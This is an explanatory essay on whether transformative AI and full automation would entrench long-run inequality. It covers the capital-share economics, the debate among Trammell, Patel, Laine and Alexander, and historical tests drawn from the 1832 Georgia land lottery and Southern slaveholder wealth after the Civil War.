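# Long-run inequality from transformative AI: whether today's distribution predicts it, and whether to debate it now

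## What is being distributed, and how the debate began

The debate about long-run inequality from transformative AI is about who would earn, own and control what, and for how long, if machines came to do nearly all work. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most people today live mainly on wages, and their work also gives them some bargaining power, because employers and states need it. If machines could do the same work more cheaply, income would go to whoever owns or commands the machines. Some writers conclude that the distribution of wealth at that moment would become fixed for centuries and extend to resources in space. Others reply that today's property claims will not survive such a change, that even a tiny share of the wealth would be ample, or that the first question is who directs the AI systems.

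Part of the disagreement comes from the word "distribution", which has at least four meanings in this debate. The economist Branko Milanović complained in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026) that many pieces on AI have "everything mixed up", which is a fair criticism of writing on this topic.

### Income, wealth, power over AI, and claims on space

Income is what a person receives over a year, including wages, interest, dividends, rent and payments from the state. Wealth is what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts. Economists measure inequality in both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for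 wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Directing AI means having the practical power to decide what the most capable AI systems do, whether or not one owns them. An executive or a government committee can decide which instructions an AI company's systems follow without owning any shares, and a pension fund with a large block of shares can have no say. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, drew attention to this difference between ownership and control in a comment under *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post of early 2026. He quoted *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario he helped write, in which billionaires become trillionaires but still rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

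Space resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth that a technologically advanced civilisation could reach and use. Earth intercepts roughly one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats wealth on Earth as minor compared with a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of solar collectors around a star.

Almost nobody holds a claim of this kind today, and there is little law on the subject. The 1979 Moon Treaty, as quoted in O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE*, forbids any state, organisation or person to own any part of the Moon or its resources in place, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A 2015 American law gives companies some of the authority they would need to mine in space, according to the Federation of American Scientists. With so few space claims today from which to predict a later distribution, anyone who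 makes a forecast has to assume a rule for turning something else into a claim, such as money, military reach, citizenship, or being alive on a particular date.

Two invented neighbours in Washington show how differently one person can rank in income, wealth and power over AI. One is a government official who earns 150,000 dollars a year, rents her flat and owes 40,000 dollars more in student loans than she has in savings. She also sits on a five-member committee that must approve any change the leading AI company makes to whose orders its best system will follow. Her income is well above the American median, her wealth puts her in the bottom quarter, and she is one of a few dozen people on Earth with this much power to direct AI. The other neighbour left that company last year with 30 million dollars in shares that pay no dividend and that he cannot yet sell, and he has no job. His income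 is zero, his wealth is near the top, he has as much say over the AI system as any other customer, and, like her, he owns nothing in space.

If machines take over all paid work, she loses her salary, and if only property counted, she would be destitute while he grew richer. But if her committee keeps control of the AI system, it may be able to decide whether the company's shares keep paying anyone, so it isn't obvious which of the two will end up better off.

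The four things turn into one another. Wealth yields income, saved income becomes wealth, and both can buy influence over AI. That influence could in turn change who holds the other three. Much of the disagreement among the writers below is about how easily each converts into the others.

A share is also different from an amount. If someone's share of world wealth falls to a tenth of what it was while the total grows a thousandfold, they end up a hundred times richer, so "inequality will explode" and "everyone will be rich" can both be true.

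### Terms, and what "long-run" means

Full automation is the state in which machines can do every productive task, so that human labour no longer limits output. It matters for inequality through the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets and not to workers. In developed countries this has moved between 20 and 40 per cent, as Trammell and Patel report. If all assets earn the same return, a person's share of national income before taxes and transfers is

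(1 − *a*) × share of all wages + *a* × share of all capital,

where *a* is the capital share. A worker on the average wage with no assets receives 70 per cent of the average income when *a* is 0.3, and 10 per cent when *a* is 0.9. As *a* approaches 1 the worker's income approaches zero, and the distribution of income becomes the distribution of wealth.

Whether accumulating machines raises or lowers the capital share *a* depends on how well machines can replace people. Suppose a country's machines earn 100 and its workers 300, so the capital share is 25 per cent. The stock of machines then doubles while the workforce stays the same. If there are too few workers to operate the new machines, the earnings of each machine may fall by more than half. Machines might then earn 90 in total and workers 370, reducing the capital share to about 20 per cent. Economists call inputs that behave this way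 gross complements. If the new machines can mostly run without people, machines might earn 180 in total and workers 315, raising the capital share to about 36 per cent. Economists would then call machines and workers gross substitutes. These figures are made up, but the direction of the change defines the terms. The usual view is that capital and labour have been complements so far, and forecasts of extreme inequality rest on the expectation that advanced AI will make them substitutes.

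Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Aligned AI reliably pursues the goals it was meant to pursue. Alignment doesn't determine who chooses those goals, so a perfectly aligned system could serve an electorate, a board of directors or a dictator.

"Long-run" can mean decades, centuries, or the whole period in which anyone uses space resources, which could be billions of years. Over decades, most of the people affected are already alive, and ordinary tax law matters a great deal. Over centuries, the answer depends on inheritance and on how long institutions last. Over the longest period, even small risks add up. A division of wealth with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in any given decade has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. Anyone who predicts a permanent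 division therefore has to explain why the risk of upset would fall almost to zero. Lock-in means a state of affairs that, once reached, is very hard to change for a very long time. One argument for expecting it is that AI might suppress the wars, revolutions and squandered inheritances that used to break up fortunes.

### The debate in order

The debate started from the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless heavy redistribution or a large shock intervenes. Once the first text applied this idea to AI, others soon followed.

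- Late 2024: Rudolf Laine published an essay on capital and human ambition after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the work people do), in which he argued that those who hold capital when AI replaces labour would keep a permanent advantage.
- Early 2025: Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* with eight reasons for doubt, among them human extinction, government intervention and the settlement of space.
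- December 2025: Trammell and Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.
- January 2026: *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, called it unwise to expect present property rights to last indefinitely into an age of superintelligence.
- Early 2026: *On Owning Galaxies* attacked the same assumption in the form of the belief that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies.
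- January 2026: Alexander made fun of the scramble for wealth in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on the ground that even the losers under an oligarchy would probably be very well off.
- July 2026: The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, whose epilogue gives people tradable claims on space.
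- July 2026: *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objected that the wealthy would buy up those claims and that the result would be a permanent underclass.
- August 2026: The research organisation Forethought took up the problem of enforcing the law between distant galaxies in *A nightwatchman on every probe*.
- September 2026: Milanović and Nils Gilman predicted that AI would undo meritocracy in *The End Of Upward Mobility*.
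- November 2026: The economist Kaushik Basu proposed in *Why a universal basic income is not enough* that ordinary people should receive a share of the profits of the global economy.

The phrase "permanent underclass" made the subject popular. It refers to people who would own little when AI replaces labour and could never catch up. It spread in the form "you have X years to escape the permanent underclass". According to Alexander, the people who repeat it are mostly well-off Silicon Valley residents who worry about missing out on becoming oligarchs. He later added in *Open Thread 415* that some people might indeed stay richer than their neighbours for good, but that wealth is only one kind of inequality that could become permanent.

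Most of this literature consists of blog posts, forum threads and scenarios, and much of it is conditional. Trammell and Patel, for example, ask what follows if Piketty's model holds in a world where capital drives growth, and make no claim about when AGI will arrive. The writers also have different concerns. Basu is worried about billionaires and democracy on Earth, and cites the *World Inequality Report 2026* for the finding that the richest 0.001 per cent hold three times as much wealth as the poorest half of humanity. The critics of *AI 2040* are worried about how galaxies would be distributed. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario's team moved the material on galaxy auctions out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington.

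### Two questions, eight steps

These texts raise two questions. The first is whether the near-term distribution of AI wealth or power predicts the long-run distribution, and the second is whether the matter deserves effort now. A commenter under *Contra AI 2040* suggested that it might make "a more interesting debate post-singularity", when superintelligence exists and can advise on it. The post itself gives a reason not to wait: people who expect the distribution to become permanent will take reckless risks beforehand to secure a good share, and may fight safety measures that delay their gains. The wait might also be short. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

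Whether today's distribution predicts the later one does not settle whether to debate it now. Today's distribution might be a very good predictor, but effort would be wasted if nobody can change it. It might also predict nothing because a single decision about the rules will override it, and effort spent on that decision could then be very valuable.

The judgement takes eight steps:

1. Forecast how shares of wealth would develop under full automation if property rights held and nobody redistributed.
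2. Test the forecast against history, in particular against how long large fortunes have actually lasted.
3. Check whether anyone would still honour today's claims after the transition.
4. Trace how the people who direct AI would affect who gets what.
5. Work out how much the size of a share matters to the person who holds it.
6. Separate the decisions that somebody must take early from those that can wait.
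7. Assess the measures that governments and companies could adopt now.
8. Compare all this with other uses of the same effort, above all work on who directs AI.

A negative result at one step can make another step more important. For example, if nobody would honour share certificates after the transition, a forecast of wealth shares would be useless, but who directs AI would matter more, because those people would decide how to divide things up again.

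## How to forecast shares of wealth after full automation

Suppose for now that property rights survive full automation and that governments redistribute nothing. Forecasting who ends up with what then requires knowing capital's share of income, how capital is distributed at the start, and how fast each owner's capital grows afterwards. Most of the argument over Trammell and Patel's forecast has been about capital's share of income. Over a century or more, though, a small but lasting difference between owners' growth rates can matter more than either that share or the starting distribution.

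### Deriving the capital share

Economists often describe how machines replace people with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, measures how strongly firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms then use about 20 per cent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. With output Y, capital K and labour L, the function is

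Yᵐ = bKᵐ + (1 − b)Lᵐ, with m = (σ − 1)/σ,

where b is a weight between 0 and 1. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use its limit, Y = KᵇL¹⁻ᵇ.)

If firms compete for capital, they pay its owners what one more unit adds to output, which is b(Y/K)¹⁻ᵐ. Multiplying by K gives the total income of capital, and dividing by Y gives the capital share:

a = b(K/Y)ᵐ = bkᵐ / (bkᵐ + 1 − b),

where k is capital per worker. When σ is below 1, m is negative and capital and labour are gross complements. When σ is above 1, m is positive and they are gross substitutes.

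In this example, the weight is one third, so the capital share starts at a third, and capital per worker rises from 1 to 100 while technology and the workforce stay the same. If σ is 0.5, m is −1 and kᵐ is 0.01, so the share falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 2), or about 0.5 per cent. If σ is 2, m is 0.5 and kᵐ is 10, so the share rises to 10/12, or 83 per cent. The table also shows other values of σ and the effect on wages.

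| Elasticity σ | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times the start | 2.2 times the start |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 1.25 | 56% | 7.7 times | 5.1 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times |
| Infinite | 98% | 34 times | unchanged |

At σ = 2 the workers' share shrinks from two thirds to one sixth and yet the wage quadruples, because output has grown sixteenfold.

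### Past estimates and machines that need no workers

The evidence on σ mostly points to a value below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, dated 1961 to 2017. It found very robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not substitute easily for labour. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares, which is consistent with σ below 1. Inventors put most of their effort into saving labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Growth at the frontier has also been roughly steady for centuries. If machines had been able to expand production without more workers, each improvement in them could have permanently raised the growth rate.

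Piketty held the opposite view, mainly because of evidence from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France. Both countries then had less capital relative to output than before the wars or today. The capital share should have risen if capital and labour were complements, but it dipped. This is thin support for a claim about several centuries. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found in 2014 that the pattern reverses once one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices.

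However, all of these estimates come from machines that needed people somewhere. Extra capital has lost value so quickly in the past because a worker can use only so much of it. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. A robot that can swing the hammer, repair itself and build the next robot doesn't need a worker. Once such robots exist, the old estimates no longer describe the choice firms face. Full automation therefore reverses the sign of m almost by definition, at least for goods whose buyers don't care who made them.

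There is little sign of a reversal so far. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, modelled AI as a separate kind of capital and fitted the model to data. They estimate that AI complements the combination of skilled workers and equipment, and that its weight in production is still small. According to Trammell and Patel, the capital share in US business outside farming recently reached 44 per cent on one measure, but that number is hard to interpret. Alex Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel in a 2026 interview that accounting changes may explain the whole apparent fall in the labour share.

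A product's capital share may be a better early signal if the calculation includes the labour that went into its parts and into the machines that made them. Trammell proposed this measure in the same interview with Patel. For American computers and electronics, the share has stayed near 50 per cent, even though some final assembly lines need almost no workers. It would be new for the share to approach 100 per cent for any large class of goods.

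### Whether the labour share falls to zero

Even then, the effect on the capital share of the whole economy would depend on what people buy. Suppose they buy both automated goods and things they want a human to provide, such as ballet. If automated goods become a hundred times as plentiful and people soon have enough of them, their prices may fall more than a hundredfold, and spending will shift to human services. The formula for the capital share applies here too, with automated goods in place of capital and human services in place of labour. If consumers' elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the share of spending on automated goods shrinks to almost nothing, even though machines make nearly everything.

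Imas thinks this human sector could be larger than the example of ballet suggests. A doctor's job might survive because patients will pay for a person to give them the diagnosis, even if machines do the rest. In an experiment he described to Patel, people offering real money for an art print valued it much more highly if a person had made it. When they learned there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. The premium seems to depend on feeling connected to a particular maker, which would help doctors and teachers more than people whose work is sold in many copies.

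Trammell's central prediction in the interview is that the automated share will still grow, because machines will keep producing new kinds of things to want. He imagines a Mongolian economist around 1400 who assumes that the list of goods is fixed and concludes that once everybody has enough yogurt, yurts and horses, people will spend all their money on singers. But later generations found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible part of total spending.

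The history of computing offers some support for both sides. The number of transistors has multiplied by trillions, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel mentions. But an H100, an AI chip now several years old, has lately cost more to rent than it did three years earlier, because people have found better uses for it. Imas says nobody has the consumer demand data that would settle the question. Until somebody collects it, labour shares of zero and 30 per cent are both defensible forecasts for a fully automated economy.

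The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects on different grounds that saying the capital share will rise is a much weaker claim than saying it will reach 100 per cent. People stop adding to the capital stock when the return no longer covers depreciation and the compensation they require for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Accumulation can reduce the labour share to zero only if the return stays above that minimum however much capital there is.

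An elasticity above 1 does not guarantee this. Suppose, as before, that capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of output, a gross return of 11 per cent. If σ is 2, the return falls towards a floor of 3.7 per cent as capital accumulates. Suppose also that machines lose 5 per cent of their value a year and savers require a 3 per cent return after that loss. Accumulation then stops when the gross return falls to 8 per cent. At that point capital per worker has roughly tripled and the capital share is 46 per cent, well short of 100. For accumulation to continue indefinitely, AI would have to make capital a little more than twice as productive.

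Albrecht thinks the hurdle could be far higher, because AI hardware becomes obsolete so fast. With depreciation of 30 per cent and impatience of 3 per cent, the hurdle would be 33 per cent, and capital in the example above would have to become about nine times as productive. But this probably overstates the difficulty, because it writes off old chips at 30 per cent a year while holding the productivity of new ones constant. An AI chip loses value mostly because the same money will buy a better one next year, and those better chips also add to what the economy can produce. Albrecht does say that fast progress pushes in both directions, and he doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

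In the standard model, if machines are perfect substitutes for labour, the wage stays constant while capital income grows, as the last row of the table shows. This contradicts another of his claims, that perfect substitution would make labour worthless whatever the amount of capital.

Albrecht's argument is more convincing about the transition. An economy could spend decades with a capital share of 50 to 70 per cent, during which people could still save from their wages and acquire some capital. That would delay a permanent division but would not make incomes equal. He uses the capital share as a stand-in for inequality, which he rightly calls a big assumption. If everyone earned the same wage and a handful of people owned all the capital, a capital share of 70 per cent would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.7. The highest that Trammell and Patel could find for any country in any year is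 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

### Who owns capital at the start

If everyone held the same mix of assets, the US Gini coefficient for income would end up at 0.75, the coefficient for wealth, but the mix differs. Trammell and Patel report that about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of robots. Its value lies in the building or in the people nearby. Land alone is often cheap, and the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

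The capital that would gain most from automation belongs to firms. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the public shares held by households, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, and these companies' portion of US corporate capital grew from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent at the end of 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this growth mainly to the rising importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that firms don't want to disclose. They expect the trend to continue. If a few people owned most wealth, a company would gain little from going public to raise money from everyone else.

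Stock-market listings by AI companies would widen access to their shares more than ownership of them. Suppose a company worth a trillion dollars sells a tenth of itself to American households, and the buyers resemble the people who already hold public shares. The bottom half of households would get 1 per cent of the 100 billion dollars of shares on sale, or about 15 dollars per household. Buyers would also pay the market price, so all the gains from growth before the listing would stay with founders, early employees and private funds. After the listing, though, a small saver and a billionaire could earn the same return on the same share.

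Owning an AI company may not be the best way to get a share of AI wealth. Most of the profits from railways went to people who used them to move goods, and Trammell and Patel expect the owners of whatever complements AI to do well likewise. Alexander similarly noted in Astral Codex Ten that the computing revolution did not enrich IBM in the end and the internet did not enrich Yahoo.

The starting distribution may also change before full automation arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models household saving and assumes that AI labour will benefit those with more capital at the expense of others. Households that expect this may change how much they consume, save and invest years in advance. Those with nothing to spare can't save or invest more, so the expectation alone could make the starting distribution more unequal than the present one.

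### Frozen ratios or diverging ones

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), observed that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Investors struggle to recognise exceptional people, and many of those people care more about their work than their pay. His main example was Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded two years before SpaceX but which fell far behind it. One reader objected that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, so the example may be a poor one. Laine argued that AI would remove the difficulty, because anyone who can pay for the computers can run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they like. Talented newcomers without money could then no longer overtake people who are already rich, so he expected early capital holders to keep their advantage permanently.

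This amounts to a claim about rank. Summarising it in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander turns it into a claim about exact shares by adding the premise that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. All fortunes then multiply by the same factor, and someone with a thousand times more than his neighbour still has a thousand times more. Laine has since complained that people thought his essay was about inequality between humans, when he mainly meant that states and companies would have less reason to care about people in general.

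Equal returns don't freeze the ratios on their own. A fortune grows at its owner's saving rate multiplied by the return, where the saving rate is the part of the return that the owner reinvests. If one fortune grows at rate g and another at rate h, the ratio between them changes over t years by a factor of

((1 + g)/(1 + h))ᵗ.

This factor is 1 only if g and h are equal, so people must also save at the same rate. Trammell and Patel say that for inequality to stabilise after full automation, everyone would need the same tax rate, saving rate and return, and no one's wealth could be subject to shocks. They would then expect the Gini coefficient for income to settle at a level such as 0.95.

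They think saving rates and returns will differ between people. The rich have tended to save more than the poor, but the argument doesn't depend on why, or on whether the rich as a group keep doing so. If some people persistently save more than others, they will eventually be among the richest. A commenter on Laine's essay made the same point, that patient people would slowly gain influence after AGI.

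Returns differ because some investments have fixed costs that only large fortunes can cover. Between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to their ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments. Small companies often grow fastest while they are still private and closed to most savers. Until now founders without inherited money have received part of that growth, which has helped to change the ranking of fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when machines that somebody already owns do the work of entrepreneurs. Equal access to AI advisers would help less than it seems to, because a larger budget might still buy better advice. But AI could narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings and value private firms. Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close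 completely, which seems reasonable, but they don't estimate how large it would be.

How quickly a group's share of wealth rises depends mostly on how much faster its wealth grows than everyone else's. Suppose a group owns 1 per cent of all capital. If its wealth grows at 6 per cent a year and everyone else's at 5 per cent, it holds about 2.5 per cent after a century and reaches half after about 485 years. If the rates are 30 and 20 per cent, it holds about 97 per cent after a century and reaches half after 57 years.

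A lead of ten percentage points is less implausible than it may seem, because a high return turns a modest difference in reinvestment into a larger gap in growth. Suppose the group reinvests 90 per cent of its returns and everybody else reinvests 80 per cent. At a return of 5 per cent, their fortunes grow at 4.5 and 4 per cent a year, and the group's share of wealth rises from 1 to 1.6 per cent in a century. At a return of 30 per cent, the same reinvestment rates produce growth of 27 and 24 per cent, and the share reaches about 10 per cent over the same period.

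A more serious problem with the second case is that growth of 30 per cent a year can't continue for a century without running into physical limits. World wealth would have to increase about 2.6 billion times. If growth at these rates stopped once world wealth had increased a thousandfold, in year 37, the group would own 16 per cent of it. After a millionfold increase, in year 69, the group would own about 72 per cent. Full concentration therefore requires both an enormous expansion, probably well beyond Earth, and a lasting difference in growth rates. Trammell and Patel make no claim about how long growth would last.

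### Risk and the Kelly rule

People who save at the same rate and have the same investments available can still end up with different shares of wealth because they take different amounts of risk. An investor who follows the Kelly rule takes the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice maximises long-run growth under ordinary luck.

An investment might each year either double the money in it or lose 60 per cent of it, with equal probability, while cash earns nothing. The average gain is 20 per cent a year, but one good year and one bad year turn 100 dollars into 80. After fifty good and fifty bad years, an investor who kept everything invested has almost nothing left. An investor who follows the Kelly rule starts each year with one third of the fortune invested. A good year then multiplies the fortune by 1.33 and a bad one by 0.8, a gain of nearly 7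 per cent over the two. After the same century, this investor has about 25 times the original sum, while someone who kept everything in cash has no more than at the start.

Trammell and Patel state the general result, simplified here. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and at least some people invest approximately as the rule prescribes. Over time, the probability that those people own at least 99 per cent of the world approaches 1, and the same holds for any other fraction below 100 per cent. So the ratios would not freeze even if Alexander's premise about equal advisers were true. The result gives no timescale, though, and convergence could be very slow if most people followed nearly the same strategy. If everyone left the decision to the same AI adviser with the same instructions, they would invest identically, and this process would not change their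 shares.

### Heirs, latecomers and poor countries

Today most people save from their wages when young and spend much of those savings in old age, so each generation partly starts afresh. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. An heir who squandered a fortune could not earn it back, and neither could his descendants. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to put more of their wealth in trusts that limit what heirs may spend. Charitable foundations would grow too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 30 per cent could do so and still grow by about a quarter annually.

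Large families used to divide large fortunes. If a tycoon and each of his descendants had four children, the great-grandchildren would each inherit one sixty-fourth. In his reply to Laine in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that this works better when returns are low, and that artificial wombs and robot nannies might allow the rich to have thousands of children. The rate of return shouldn't affect relative wealth if everybody earns the same rate. A rich family that doubles in size every generation, while the rest of the population stays constant, loses a thousandfold advantage per head in ten generations, whatever the rate. Alexander still doubts that this would equalise wealth much, because some plutocrats would keep their fortunes whole, and a few such families would be enough to preserve extreme inequality.

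His more interesting objection to frozen ratios is that ordinary people who save would change them. Suppose returns are a thousandfold a year for a short time and the state pays everyone 50,000 dollars a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has 25 million dollars at the start of the second year, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next 50,000. Thousandfold returns are an extreme assumption, but lower returns would have the same effect more slowly. Someone who invests the same 25,000 dollars a year later will stay a thousand times poorer than the first saver if both then earn the same return. Alexander concludes that in a much larger future population the widest gap might be between the eight billion people alive at the transition and everyone born later.

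Trammell and Patel also expect a wide gap between generations, because if people live much longer and keep their capital until death, their children will wait longer to inherit it. A forecast that follows only the shares of present owners misses both effects. Alexander gives other reasons to doubt Laine's conclusion, and he thinks it quite likely that governments would tax the largest fortunes heavily enough to undo it. This is a different kind of objection, since Laine's ratios assume no such intervention.

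Full automation would end the process that has let poor countries grow faster than rich ones, on average, for the past 75 years. Poor countries have had plenty of workers and too little equipment, so importing machines and methods raised their output quickly. When output no longer depends on workers, that advantage disappears, and a country's income per person becomes roughly proportional to its capital per person. For example, suppose a poor country has access to the same technology as a rich one but only one twentieth of the capital per person. If σ is 1 and capital has a weight of one third, the poor country's income per person is about 37 per cent of the rich country's. Full automation would reduce that to 5 per cent, even if the amount of capital in each country stayed the same.

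Countries with the right natural resources might do better, and the Gulf states are already attracting data centres with their oil. But Trammell and Patel note that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of what lies in poor countries, including about half in South Africa. This could change if machines multiplied until land, energy or metals became scarce. The owners of those resources would then collect a growing share of all income, and the forecast would need to identify them separately.

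### The inputs that matter most

The capital share is most sensitive to σ when σ is near 1. In the hundredfold example, the share is 14 per cent if σ is 0.8 and 56 per cent if σ is 1.25. Historical estimates cannot show whether σ would be above or below 1 in a fully automated economy, because that depends on future machines and tastes. Once the capital share is well above one half, its exact level affects how people live more than it affects who owns what.

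Shares of wealth depend far more on the difference in growth rates, and how long it lasts, than on the starting position. If the group in the example began with 0.1 per cent of all capital instead of 1 per cent, and its capital grew at 30 per cent a year while everyone else's grew at 20, it would own half of everything after 86 years instead of 57. But if the group began with 1 per cent and kept its ten-point lead for only twenty years, after which all fortunes grew at the same rate, its share would stay at just under 5 per cent.

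The two forecasts disagree about whether the near-term distribution predicts the long-run one. If Laine's ratios hold exactly as Alexander gave them, today's shares of capital will be the future shares. If Trammell and Patel are right, today's distribution mainly determines who could end up owning the wealth, and the patient minority of those people will own it. A list of the richest people at full automation would then be a poor guide to their heirs' holdings three centuries later, although almost all the eventual owners might well have ancestors on it. Information about saving rules, trusts and access to private investments would predict more, but nobody has measured how any of these would work when machines manage the money.

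## How to check the forecast against history

No society has ever run without human labour, so history offers no direct test of the forecast. It can still be used to test one assumption behind the forecast, that people who own more property at the start will have correspondingly richer heirs. Ordinary records of rich families are poor evidence for this, because a family that was rich in 1850 and is rich today may have passed on its money or whatever made it rich, such as schooling or useful friends. Separating the two requires an event that changed who owned what without changing the people. For example, a lottery gives property to some people at random, and a war or revolution can take property away.

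In each case, the channel through which an advantage passed, or failed to pass, to the next generation matters more here than the outcome, because a result that depends on wages is weak evidence about a world in which labour earns nothing.

### Property won by chance

In 1832 Georgia held a lottery for land it had taken from the Cherokee. Almost any white man who had lived in the state for three years could enter, and about 98 per cent of those eligible did. Officials drew some 85,000 names from one drum. They drew slips from a second drum, and each slip was either blank or gave the location of one of 18,309 parcels of 160 acres. A winner could sell his parcel at once without seeing it.

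Bleakley and Ferrie (2015), in *Shocking Behavior*, searched the 1850 census for men who had probably been eligible for the lottery, judging by whether they had a child born in Georgia in the years just before the draw and none born elsewhere in those years. They found 14,306 such men and matched 1,758 to exactly one name on the published list of winners. Eighteen years after the lottery, winners were on average about 748 dollars richer than the others, which was five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. But their sons were no richer than the losers' sons in 1860 or 1870. Winners were also no more likely to have sent their children to school, and their grandchildren were no more likely to be able to read.

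If the winners had divided the 748 dollars among their children, each would have received about 140 dollars. Bleakley and Ferrie's estimate for the sons is not precise enough to firmly rule out that they still had that much in 1870, but it does rule out growth at rates much above 3 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, 140 dollars in 1850 would have become about 370 by 1870. So whatever the sons received did not compound as the forecast in the previous section requires.

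Yet in the same group of families, richer fathers did have richer sons. A father with 10 per cent more wealth had a son with 1.3 to 2.8 per cent more. If the money itself caused this correlation, doubling a father's wealth would make his sons 9 to 21 per cent richer. The sons of lottery winners gained less than the correlation implied. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that families were passing on something other than money.

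Not all the winners stayed richer. *Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2013) reports that the poorest third of winners were about as poor in 1850 as the poorest third of losers. Nearly all the gains were in the upper half of the distribution, and wealth was more unequal among winners than among losers. The likely reason is that some winners were better at holding on to wealth. Others may have spent the money early, lacked the skill to run a farm, or taken reckless risks, and we can't tell from the data which of these mattered most. This fits Trammell and Patel's patient minority better than it fits frozen ratios, because the prizes were random and differences between the owners still affected who had the money eighteen years later.

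Some windfalls have lasting effects. Villarreal (2025) studied the Creek Freedmen, Black landholders in Oklahoma, some of whom became richer in the early twentieth century when drillers struck oil on their allotments. The location of the oil was as good as random. The money had only modest direct effects on the assets these families accumulated, but their children worked less, stayed in school longer and reached higher levels of education. The results may differ from those in Georgia because by then schooling paid better and lack of money was a bigger obstacle to it. In Oklahoma the lasting advantage came through education, which is valuable to an heir mainly while someone will pay for educated labour.

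### Fortunes lost in war and revolution

War is one of the few forces that can level a wealth distribution quickly. In 1860 about half the wealth of the American South was legal title to enslaved people, although only 21 per cent of white households owned anyone. The Civil War cancelled that wealth, almost everywhere without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 per cent at the median and by 75 per cent at the 90th percentile. A household at the 90th percentile had 14 times as much wealth as one at the median before the war and 10 times as much after it.

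The levelling did not last within the white South. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, found that the sons of slaveholders had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and the grandsons completely by 1940. Ager and colleagues' 2019 working paper gives the details. They compared families at the same percentile of national wealth in 1860 that had held more or less of it in enslaved people. They linked about 200,000 household heads to the 1870 census and 350,000 sons to the 1900 census. Since they could identify only some slaveholders directly, they relied mostly on surnames typical of slaveholders in each county. Their figures imply that a slaveholder had about 38 per cent less wealth in 1870 than a man without slaves who had been equally rich before the war. About half of that loss would still have been visible in 1900 if sons had inherited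 it in the usual proportion, so the sons recovered faster than expected.

Ager and colleagues think social networks are the most likely channel, though they can't isolate the effect. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry daughters of other slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less than their own. Relatives and friends also helped them into trade and industry. In North Carolina, more than 60 per cent of textile mill owners came from planter or other landed families. The planters had also kept their land, because proposals to confiscate it had failed by 1866, and they lobbied for laws that made it harder for freed workers to leave. The war therefore destroyed the planters' wealth in slaves but left them with land, connections and political influence.

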